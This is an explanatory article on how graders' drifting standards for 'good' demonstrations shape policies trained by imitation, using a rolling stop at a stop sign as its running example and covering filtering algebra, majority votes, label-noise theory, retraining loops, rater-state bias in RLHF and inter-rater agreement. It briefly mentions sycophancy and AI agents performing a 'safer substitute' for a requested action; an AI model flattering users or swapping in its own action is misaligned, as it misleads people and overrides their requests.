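# How shifting human standards for good demonstrations affect policies trained by imitation

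## How graded demonstrations become training data

Imitation learning trains an AI system to reproduce recorded examples of behaviour, called demonstrations. Developers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and chatbots. The demonstrations are mostly things that people did, such as driving a stretch of road, guiding a robot arm through a movement or writing an answer. Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. Because people also drive badly and write bad answers, many developers employ graders (also called raters or annotators) to decide which demonstrations the system should copy. The policy then depends on what the graders mean by "good", which can differ between graders and change over months of work.

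In a hypothetical clip, a driver approaches a stop sign at an empty junction with a clear view in both directions, slows smoothly to walking pace, checks both ways and rolls through without endangering anyone. This would not meet the legal standard in New York, where the State Senate's *Section 146 Stop* page gives the statutory meaning of a required stop as "complete cessation from movement". A grader with a long queue of clips may still judge that the driver handled the junction well.

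### From the road to the policy

The car's log of the junction holds camera frames, the car's speed and the path it took. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that a driving log gives one human path per scene, without a quality label or the other paths that would have worked.

Most logged driving is also uneventful. According to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), most frames in a log show lane keeping at near-constant speed, and events governed by traffic rules are rare. Imitation is the standard approach for end-to-end driving, in which a model goes from sensor data to a planned path, so developers search their logs for useful material. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for unusual situations. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept about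 30% of that. Such a search would probably discard our empty junction, but a search for ordinary competent driving would keep it.

Next, a grader watches the clip and judges it, sometimes by answering one short question. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked graders to answer yes or no to whether the driving followed reasonable practice in its context, and to give a brief reason. Graders usually have a written guideline, but the result depends on the grader's acceptance standard, which is what that person requires in practice before marking a demonstration as good. If the guideline calls for obeying traffic signs and the grader accepts the rolling stop anyway, the acceptance standard is looser than the guideline. A grader who regularly accepts more than some reference standard would is lenient.

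Filtering comes after grading. Tesla trains on human driving only from situations that the driver "handled well", according to an employee quoted in a book passage that Greenspun (2023) reproduces. Other filters rely less on judgement. The pipeline in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the recorded path at a real stop sign as the expert example only if the driver made a complete stop, which the driver in our clip did not. A filter can also use the motion alone. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) ranks robot demonstrations by jerkiness and treats the smoother ones as better, with good results on its robot tasks. Applied to driving, a ranking like that would probably place the rolling stop in our clip above a full stop.

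If the clip passes, it enters training as a set of pairs: what the car's sensors recorded at a given moment (s) and what the driver did (a). In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, training adjusts the policy π until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. With a filter in front, that becomes

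L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where wᵢ is 1 if the graders accepted the demonstration and 0 if they rejected it. By this stage the grader's opinion has shrunk to one digit. For the same number of recorded moments, an accepted roll counts for exactly as much as an accepted full stop, and nothing in the formula marks either of them as illegal. The method rests on the assumption, set out in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), that the expert acts optimally. In a graded dataset it is the graders who have to make that assumption true.

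A single digit for a whole clip is also coarse, since the gentle approach and the look both ways are worth copying even if the roll is not. In robotics, *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by discarding the faulty subtasks of a demonstration and keeping the rest.

### Three uses of a human grade

Developers use human grades in at least three ways, and only some of them amount to imitation.

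When graders only choose which demonstrations a policy copies, the training is imitation in the strict sense, because the policy learns to repeat recorded actions. An automatic check can replace the graders. In a comparison experiment in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robot policy attempted each simulated task 30 times, and the researchers retrained it on its own successes with the ordinary imitation loss.

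Behaviour cloning on recordings that graders accepted already optimises for the graders' approval, though weakly and indirectly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that copying a filtered dataset pushes up a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. Let R be 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 otherwise, let π be the policy, and let μ be the process that produced the recordings. The chance that the policy behaves acceptably is the average of R under π, which equals the average of (π/μ)·R over the recordings, provided the policy does nothing that μ never does. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, that average is at least the average of R·(1 + log π − log μ). Training can change only the R·log π term, and maximising that term is behaviour cloning on the accepted recordings. The proof takes R = 1 to mean a correct answer,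 but the algebra is the same if it means that a grader accepted the recording.

Waymo's raters score several alternative paths for the same scene. A model generates as many as 64 candidates, software narrows these to a dozen or fewer, and the rater picks three and scores each from 0 to 10. Whether training with such scores counts as imitation depends on how they are used. Xu and colleagues built them into a benchmark, where a planner earns the score of the rated path it comes closest to, and one team of outside researchers used that benchmark score as a reward in reinforcement learning. That is not imitation, because the policy is rewarded for its score rather than for matching a recording. Rao and colleagues made many variants of each recorded path, scored them by simulation with no human graders, and used the best ones as extra targets to copy. This is still imitation because the policy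 learns by matching those paths, even though nobody drove them.

In the remaining use, a rater compares two outputs of a model and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which outputs people will rate highly, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is not imitation either, because the model can learn behaviour that no demonstration contains. Chatbot developers commonly combine RLHF with imitation. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that fine-tuning a language model on human-written answers is behaviour cloning, and that developers can also skip the reward model and fine-tune directly on the answers that raters preferred, which again uses human judgements to filter the training data.

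The effect of a lenient grader depends on how the grades are used. If they decide which demonstrations to keep, a rolling stop enters the training set unchanged. If raters score alternatives, the rolling stop scores somewhat higher than it would under a strict rater. If raters compare demonstrations, it may beat a clumsy full stop, which gives the reward model one more training example of people preferring smoothness.

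### What "good" contains

Waymo's raters combine safety, legality, reaction time, needless braking and efficiency into one score, so one quality can make up for another. Each path starts at 10 and loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. A rolling stop whose only fault is legal would score 8, the same as a lawful stop with a harsh brake and a long hesitation before pulling away. Two major faults still leave a path at 6, the lowest score that Xu and colleagues regard as safe and feasible, although raters may deduct more when faults coincide.

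Designers of automatic scores face the same choice. EPDMS, a score used in the NAVSIM driving benchmark, treats some rules as vetoes and averages others. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on a multiplied term, such as collisions, makes the whole score zero, while the averaged terms allow compromise between, say, comfort and progress. Lane keeping is averaged, with 2 of the 16 parts of the weight, and progress has 5, according to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). Failing lane keeping completely therefore lowers the average by one eighth, the same as making 40% less progress than the reference. Running a red light, by contrast, makes the whole score zero. None of the nine terms covers stop signs, and Song, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *DriveCritic* that a path that ignores one might score well.

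A human grader with a yes/no button follows no published weights. The grader decides whether a missing stop disqualifies the clip or merely counts against it, and may decide differently on another day. Song and colleagues found no widely accepted rubric for finer trade-offs of this kind, such as a small lane offset to get past a stopped vehicle, and asked for pairwise preferences instead of scores.

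Failing every demonstration that breaks a rule would not solve the problem, because breaking a rule is sometimes right. The graders in *DriveJudge* marked a driver as reasonable who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, and marked others as unreasonable who ran a red light or cut a corner through the opposite lane. Sun and colleagues had selected segments in which human driving scored badly on automatic rules, yet the graders labelled only 15.3% of the two-second windows from those segments as failures. Because the rules also cover comfort and progress, this figure doesn't measure how often graders excused illegal driving, but it does show how often people overrule the rules when asked to consider context.

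A tolerated violation is a breach of a written rule in a demonstration that graders accept. Both a crash and a rolling stop can qualify, and the label "good" does not distinguish between them. Some pipelines build the tolerance in. Sun and colleagues train their automatic judge to disregard a rule wherever a human driver scored badly on it and a grader called the driving reasonable. Cao and colleagues use no grader, and their benchmark drops the penalty whenever the human driver in the same scene broke the same rule. Their reasons are sensible (labelling errors, and justified manoeuvres such as passing an obstacle), but the exemption also applies when the human driver was simply careless.

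### Five ways the clip's label can change

Even if the guideline requires a complete stop, a clip without one could have ended up in the dataset labeled "good" in at least five different ways.

| What happened | The clip's label | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | "Good", because the grader misjudged the speed | The same grader looks again and rejects it |
| Lasting disagreement | "Good" from grader A and "not good" from grader B, every time | Both grade the same clip |
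| Drift within one grader | "Not good" from A in March, "good" from A in September, while B still rejects it | Old clips return to A unannounced |
| Drift shared by the team | "Not good" from everyone in March, "good" from everyone in September | Clips with a fixed reference grade, mixed into the work |
| Deliberate change of guideline | "Not good" under version 1, "good" under version 2, which permits a slow roll at an empty junction | A version number stored with the label |

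Label drift here means that the standard for accepting clips changes while the label's name stays the same. (Elsewhere it can mean that one label has become more common in the data.) Both kinds of grader drift in the table are label drift in this sense. A new guideline also changes the standard, but it does so openly.

Separating slips from real disagreement requires asking graders for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a language task in two rounds. Annotators first explained each label, then judged whether each explanation held up. A label counts as human variation if it has a valid reason behind it and as an error if it doesn't. For the clip, "there was nobody to yield to" is a reason that another grader can weigh, while "I thought the car had stopped" is a mistake about what happened.

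A single changed label doesn't show that a grader's standards have drifted, because people are inconsistent anyway. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label instances of a rhetorical figure in research papers, with "annoying" among the labels. Each was shown 80 repeats without being told, and they gave the same label again to 61 and 67 of them. One annotator switched to "annoying" about as often as away from it, which looks like noise. The other's rate of "annoying" on one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. The items came in random order, so a shift in the annotator's standards is the likelier explanation, though there were too few repeats to confirm it.

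Falling accuracy can also look like drift. In an image-labelling dataset with known right answers, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Some of that decline may come from lost attention rather than a change in the annotators' standards.

Drift across a whole team is the hardest to see. If every grader relaxes at the same pace, measures of agreement stay high, even after a correction for lucky guesses. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), where two reviewers graded an AI agent over several months, acknowledges that a drift shared by both could not be distinguished from a change in the agent. If the share of stop-sign clips marked "good" goes up, either the drivers have improved or the graders have become more lenient. Grades on anchor items, the clips with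 a fixed reference grade in the table, can show which has happened. The wording of the question may help too, since "Did the wheels stop turning?" leaves a grader much less room for judgement than "Was this handled well?" In the same study, reviewers differed in severity on items that asked for a judgement of degree, but hardly at all on items that asked whether an event had occurred.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one way a whole team of raters could shift together. Working conditions could change the raters' state, and the resulting distortion could carry through the reward model into later training. The paper presents this as a possibility to audit for, not a measured effect.

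Deliberate changes are common and often improve the data. *PrionNER* (2026), a set of medical texts, at first left the word "brain" unlabelled and later marked it as an anatomical location. Labels that predate the change cause the trouble. If version 2 of the driving guideline permits the roll and nobody regrades the March clips, the filter will reject a roll from March and accept an identical one from September. Song and colleagues refined their guideline during annotation, then checked every label in their test set against the final version.

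## What theory predicts when the acceptance standard shifts

Drivers commit the violations in a driving dataset, and graders, by choosing which clips to keep, change how common those violations are among the remaining clips. The size of that change can be calculated with simple algebra.

### What grading leaves behind

Suppose that a share v of the clips contain a violation, such as a rolling stop. Graders accept violating clips at a rate a_v and compliant clips at a rate a_c. Accepted violations then make up v·a_v of the original clips and accepted compliant driving makes up (1 − v)·a_c, so the share of violations in the training set is

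v' = v·a_v / (v·a_v + (1 − v)·a_c)

This is Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the same step rejection sampling and use it to turn one probability distribution into another, as *Bayesian inference via rejection filtering* (2015) explains. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) applies a version of it to image generators that train on their own accepted outputs.

The table takes a dataset in which 60% of clips contain a violation and graders accept 90% of the compliant ones.

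| Violating clips that graders accept | All clips that graders accept | Violations in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 14% |
| 20% | 48% | 25% |
| 50% | 66% | 45% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |

Drift is most harmful when the standard starts out strict. Moving from 10% to 20% adds 11 percentage points of violations, while moving from 80% to 90% adds only 3. The overall acceptance rate rises by 6 points in both cases, so a manager who watches only that rate can't tell the two shifts apart.

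The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because grading multiplies the odds of a violation by a_v/a_c. Grading therefore reduces the share of violations only if graders accept violating clips less often than compliant ones. Graders who care a lot about smoothness may do the opposite, because a rolling stop often looks smoother than a full one. If they accept 90% of the rolling stops but only 70% of the lawful stops, grading raises the share of violations from 60% to 66%.

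The formula describes a large set of clips correctly whatever the reasons behind the grades, because a_v and a_c are just averages over that set. It would be a mistake to apply the rates from one month, city or team of graders to another.

### When more graders help

One remedy for a lenient grader is to ask five people and follow the majority. If each accepts a violating clip 30% of the time, and they err independently, the majority accepts it 16% of the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the general result that when independent voters are each right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

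Once most graders are lenient, taking a majority vote makes a violating clip more likely to be accepted. If each grader has a 60% chance of accepting the clip, a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 accepts it about 98% of the time. In the dataset from the table, going from one grader to five cuts the share of violations from 33% to 20% if each grader accepts 30% of them, but raises it from 50% to 51% if each accepts 60%. Collecting more labels or averaging them doesn't solve this, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows for the related problem of checking a model's confidence against faulty labels.

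A low average error rate can also hide errors that graders make together. Suppose graders each accept 10% of violating clips on two days out of three, but a backlog on the third day leads them each to accept 70%. The average is still 30%, but a majority vote of five graders working on the same day would accept 28% of violating clips, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. A very large panel would accept 33%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

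Unanimous acceptance gives little assurance of quality here. In the backlog example, nearly every violating clip that all five graders accept comes from a backlog day. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that unanimous approval can become weaker evidence of quality if voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones.

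*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared error in a panel of nine AI judges that were each right about 68% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right roughly 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Human graders may share more or less of their error than these models do, but the same calculation applies to them.

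A panel can remove some labelling errors but not others, depending on their source. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits a labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing influences such as fatigue. Extra graders can average out the last two, but not the difficulty of the item, which affects every grader. When Chew and colleagues fitted their model to the VariErr language data, items varied most (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for labelling trials). However, they counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, so leniency shared by all the annotators would not have registered.

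### From shares to actions

A policy can break a rule at a different rate from its training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that an imitator with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent learns the average of its demonstrators' behaviour. (Later experiments with planted faults test how closely real policies match this average.) The developer still has to choose how the policy turns the learned probabilities into an action.

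A policy can sample its actions, so that if 45% of the accepted clips at a kind of junction show a rolling stop, it rolls through 45% of the time. It can instead always take the most likely action, in which case it never rolls at 45% and always rolls at 51%. In the dataset from the table, this second policy switches when graders accept 60% of violating clips. A drift from 59% to 61% would be hard to notice in the grades, but it would take the policy from always stopping to always rolling. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the same contrast for photographs of health workers, where two thirds are labelled as nurses and the rest as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that samples keeps the proportion of nurses at two thirds, while a model that picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse.

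Taking the most likely action amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, which can outperform them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of around 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move. Blunders that differ from player to player mostly cancel out. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for such a vote to work. Many drivers share the habit of rolling through stops, so a vote among them could make it permanent.

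Both options assume a choice between two actions, stop or roll. Some policies predict a speed instead, and training one to minimise squared error makes it predict the average of the recorded speeds. If 14% of the accepted clips roll through at 5 mph and the rest stop completely, the average at the line is 0.7 mph. That is slower than the rolling stops in the clips but still not a complete stop, and any nonzero share of rolling stops would keep the average above zero.

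### Leniency in some situations only

A policy chooses its action based on what its sensors record, so the filtering formula applies separately to each kind of situation the policy can distinguish. Suppose half the clips in the table's dataset come from busy junctions and half from empty ones, and 60% of the clips in each half show violations. Suppose also that graders accept 10% of the violating clips at busy junctions and 90% at empty ones.

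After grading, violations make up 14% of the clips from busy junctions and 60% of those from empty ones. Because the policy takes the likeliest action in each setting, it stops at every busy junction and rolls through every empty one. An auditor who sees only the violation rate for the whole dataset, 45%, might wrongly conclude that the policy always stops, since the rate is below half. Testing the policy only in traffic would also miss the problem.

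Drift over time works differently because the sensor data does not include the date of grading. If graders accept 10% of violating clips in the first half of a project and 90% in the second, with the same mix of junctions throughout, the dataset again ends up with 45% violations, but the policy cannot distinguish the lenient half from the strict half. It learns a 45% violation rate everywhere, and if it takes the most likely action, it always stops. However, if most of the later clips come from a city where the company has just started driving, the policy can learn to roll through stop signs in that city, and an observer could easily mistake the graders' changed standard for a local driving custom.

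In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) model sequences of labels, such as one for each moment in a recording, where the error rate changes over time. They find that methods that ignore the timing consistently do worse. By extension, this is a reason to keep the date of every grade given to a clip.

A larger body of theory covers labels whose error rate depends on the item. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sorts the models by what the error rate may depend on. In the simplest model, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In Massart noise, the chance varies from item to item but always stays below one half. Class-conditional noise has one error rate for each true class, and the two rates must usually add up to less than one. For graders, these rates are a_v (wrongly accepting) and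 1 − a_c (wrongly rejecting), so the requirement becomes a_v < a_c, which is also the condition under which grading reduces violations.

To find where learning breaks down, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare how far the noisy and the true label probabilities lie from one half. Let η be the probability that a clip is acceptable under the intended standard and η̃ the probability that a grader accepts it. The signal left in the label is

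(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the guideline rules out every rolling stop, so that η = 0. If graders accept 30% of them, the signal is 0.4, and enough data will overcome the errors. At 60%, the signal is zero, and more data from the same graders won't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share ε of situations has too little signal, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 on a yes/no task. Training on the labels as if they were correct has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as data grows, so elaborate corrections can't do much better in the worst case.

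The distribution of errors therefore matters more than their number. In one set of human image labels that Zhu and colleagues studied, 40% of the labels were wrong, but they estimated that the signal had vanished for no more than about 4% of the images. Far fewer errors could do more harm to a driving policy if they were all on rolling stops at empty junctions.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that when label errors depend on the item and its true label, learning is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions. A grading team could use anchor items as the clean examples. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of item-dependent errors leaves the order of items intact, so a ranking may survive even when the cutoff does not. A model trained on lenient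 grades might still rank a full stop above a rolling one, and a few anchor items would then be enough to reset the cutoff. This would not work if graders preferred the rolling stop.

These theorems are about classifiers that predict a label, such as an automatic judge trained on graders' verdicts. They apply to a driving policy only by analogy, though the analogy is close if the policy takes the more likely of two actions.

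### Repeated rounds

Some developers train a model on its own accepted outputs, as in the robot experiment described earlier. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the version for language models, called rejection sampling fine-tuning. If the accepted outputs of each round become the whole training set for the next, the odds of a violation after n rounds are

oddsₙ = odds₀ · (a_v/a_c)ⁿ

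With a ratio of 1.2, a violation rate that starts at 20% reaches 38% after five rounds and passes 50% in the eighth. With a ratio of 0.8, it falls to 8% after five rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for users who pick a favourite from K outputs. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by a factor that grows exponentially with its appeal. The model loses variety and ends up producing only the most appealing outputs it could produce at the start.

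The simple formula depends on several assumptions, and all of them can fail:

- The ratio stays constant. If graders get used to rolling stops as these become common, a_v rises and the growth speeds up. An accident or a complaint could have the opposite effect.
- The policy samples its actions. One that takes the likeliest action would drop a 20% violation in the first round, and would turn a 60% violation into a universal one.
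- The policy reproduces its training data exactly, including the rare cases.
- No outside data enters the loop.

Relaxing the last assumption changes the outcome greatly. Suppose half of each round's training data is the original human driving, in which the violation share is 20%. At a ratio of 1.2, the policy's violation share then levels off at 23%. If only a tenth is original data, it levels off at 59%, and with none, it approaches 100%.

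The loop without outside data is also fragile. A ratio of 1.01 eventually produces only violations and a ratio of 0.99 eventually produces none, although no one could tell such graders apart. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove a similar instability for graders who differ from one another and make random errors. They also show that small changes in the graders' preferences have only small effects if the fixed data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of each round, where K is the number of outputs graders choose from. With two outputs, that threshold is half.

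Random mistakes by graders are less worrying because they push the ratio towards one but not past it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that the loop can withstand some noisy or even malicious selection, but is vulnerable when the selection goes against what users really want.

For a growing dataset, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total bias stays below δ(m + k)/m, where m and k are the numbers of new human and model examples per round and δ is the most bias that one training run adds. With one human example for every four from the model, the limit is 5δ. The bound assumes that new human examples follow the same distribution as the first ones. Human clips accepted by the same graders as their standard drifts would violate that assumption, so a developer who relies on fresh human data to keep the loop stable has to keep the standard for that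 data fixed.

### Rater state as a possible cause

Up to this point the acceptance rates have simply changed, for whatever reason. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one reason and follow its effect through RLHF. They suppose that a rater's state s, which includes mood, attention and strain, affects how appealing each answer seems. The probability that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x is

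pₛ(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

where r is the answer's appeal in that state and σ converts a difference in appeal into a probability. The reward model never sees s. It learns from the average of pₛ over all the states that raters were in while they worked.

In the simplest case, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which moves the preference probability by δ (here a shift in preference, not Taori and Hashimoto's bias). The average is then p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the probability without the shift. If states vary at random around a stable preference, their effects cancel as labels accumulate. But if strain pushes judgements the same way for months, fδ remains however many labels the company buys, even if the raters are independent.

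Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes a shift harder to measure but does not change its size. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The backlog days described above have both problems, with f = 1/3 and δ = 60 percentage points.

Later training can enlarge a small shift. If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured answer 0.12 more reward. RLHF then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At λ = 0.1, two answers that were equally likely end up with probabilities of about 77% and 23%. Other researchers have analysed the same mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.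 Ferbach and colleagues show that when K is very large, t rounds of retraining on picked outputs are equivalent to RLHF with λ = 1/t, so a penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to ten rounds.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer all of this as a hypothesis, with a plan for an audit. They report no measured shift in any rater's preferences, and their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrations. Most of the public evidence of strain that they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that raters come to prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content adds up. Testing it would require records of individual raters, which companies do not publish. The pilot they propose would use three public versions of one language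 model to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether rater state caused the style. They say that labels staying stable over time, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, would count against their hypothesis.

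## How far graders agree with each other and with themselves

The filtering formula treats the graders' acceptance rates as known. Measuring those rates requires someone to decide which clips deserved to pass. It is easier to measure how often two people, or one person on two occasions, give the same item the same grade, so researchers usually do that instead.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose graders A and B both grade the same 100 clips.

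| | B: good | B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: bad | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They give the same grade to 80 clips, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that is luck. If their grades were unrelated, A's 60% and B's 50% acceptance rates would still lead them both to accept 30% of the clips and both to reject 20%. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes this expected agreement of 50%:

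κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that κ calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, so that calculation already accounts for one annotator being stricter than the other.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated from all the graders' pooled grades. For the table above, it is also 0.60. Alpha works with many graders, missing grades and ordered scales, on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses it because its annotators rated on a five-point scale and did not all see the same items.

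Both measures give odd results when graders accept almost everything. Suppose A accepts 96 of 100 clips and B accepts 95, and only one clip is rejected by both. Raw agreement is 93%, but chance alone would give 91.4%, so κ is only 0.19. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a κ of exactly 0.

A low κ can point to a real problem even when raw agreement is high. Two reviewers in *DelegationBench* (2026) checked 200 actions by AI agents and agreed on 95.5% of them, with a κ of 0.173. One called 197 actions correct and 3 uncertain, while the other called 192 correct and 8 incorrect, so they never agreed on any label except "correct". They disagreed about whether a safer substitute for the requested action counted as correct.

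Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is less sensitive to rare categories. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, annotators marked uses of a rhetorical figure as annoying or not, and the same labels gave an AC1 of 0.86 and a κ of 0.18. The annotators agreed that most uses were fine but seldom agreed on which ones were annoying. A filter for demonstrations is meant to catch the rare bad ones, so κ, or the share of rejections that two graders have in common, is more useful for judging it.

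Two graders can have a κ of 1 and still both apply a lax standard. Suppose 60 of 100 clips contain a violation, and both graders reject only the 10 violations that look dangerous. They agree perfectly, yet 50 of the 90 clips they accept break a rule, and each grader's κ against the guideline is 0.14. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (agreement with oneself over time), reproducibility (agreement with other people) and accuracy (agreement with a given standard). Most published figures measure reproducibility.

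### Raters who compare chatbot answers

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. With two answers to choose from, chance agreement is around half, so these figures correspond to a κ of very roughly 0.46 and 0.26.

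Agreement is somewhat higher in most of the more recent datasets. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement on preferences was close to 80% over 300 samples, and AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Such agreement can come from shared errors, as it did in the panel of nine AI judges. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared responses from AI agents that handle private information and agreed on 78.1% of preferences, with a κ of 0.606. Agreement was especially high in *IndoPref* (2025), where two groups of annotators who rated Indonesian answers reached an α of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency.

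Agreement seems to depend heavily on what raters are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the rank correlation between annotators' ratings of response pairs was 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. The *PrivacyAlign* annotators also marked whether each response omitted something it should have included. They agreed on 75.8% of these labels, about as often as on preferences, but κ was 0.120. *PrivacyAlign* attributes this largely to the low base rate, as annotators marked only 16.5% of responses. A low base rate does lower κ, but the same figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second would have agreed only about a quarter of the time.

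Even expert graders can disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. For each research question, four researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement before discussion was 53%, just above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion. Agreement was always measured between researchers from different pairs, so the rise does not simply come from partners persuading each other.

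The final benchmark kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On those 92 pairs, estimated agreement was 77%. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures come from pairs that the researchers selected for being clear, so neither is a good estimate of agreement on unfiltered proposals or directly comparable with figures from datasets that keep close calls.

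### The same person, a second time

Researchers check whether annotators agree with themselves much less often than whether they agree with each other. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. They then ran their own experiment, in which crowdworkers labelled texts for qualities such as offensiveness and sentiment. Three other recent studies had people repeat different tasks. Participants chose between chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), rated pairs of responses in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, and identified techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026).

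| Study | Who repeated what | Interval | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers, 200 texts each | Two weeks | 25.8% of labels | The figure counts changes either way |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, 75 comparisons in all | Three days | 32.0% of preferences | The figure counts changes either way |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Annotators, with the two responses in reverse order | "A substantial delay" | 0.21 to 0.33 points out of five, on average | The figure counts changes either way |
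| Markiewicz and colleagues | 25 annotators, 30 dialogues each | About three weeks | 35% of technique labels | Some techniques rose and others fell, and the total stayed flat |

Abercrombie and colleagues found that people who labelled the same texts twice gave the same label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. No individual repeated more than 81.5% of their labels. The texts were ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people probably changed their labels more often than they would on an ordinary dataset. Two earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that people become less consistent as the interval between labellings grows, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month.

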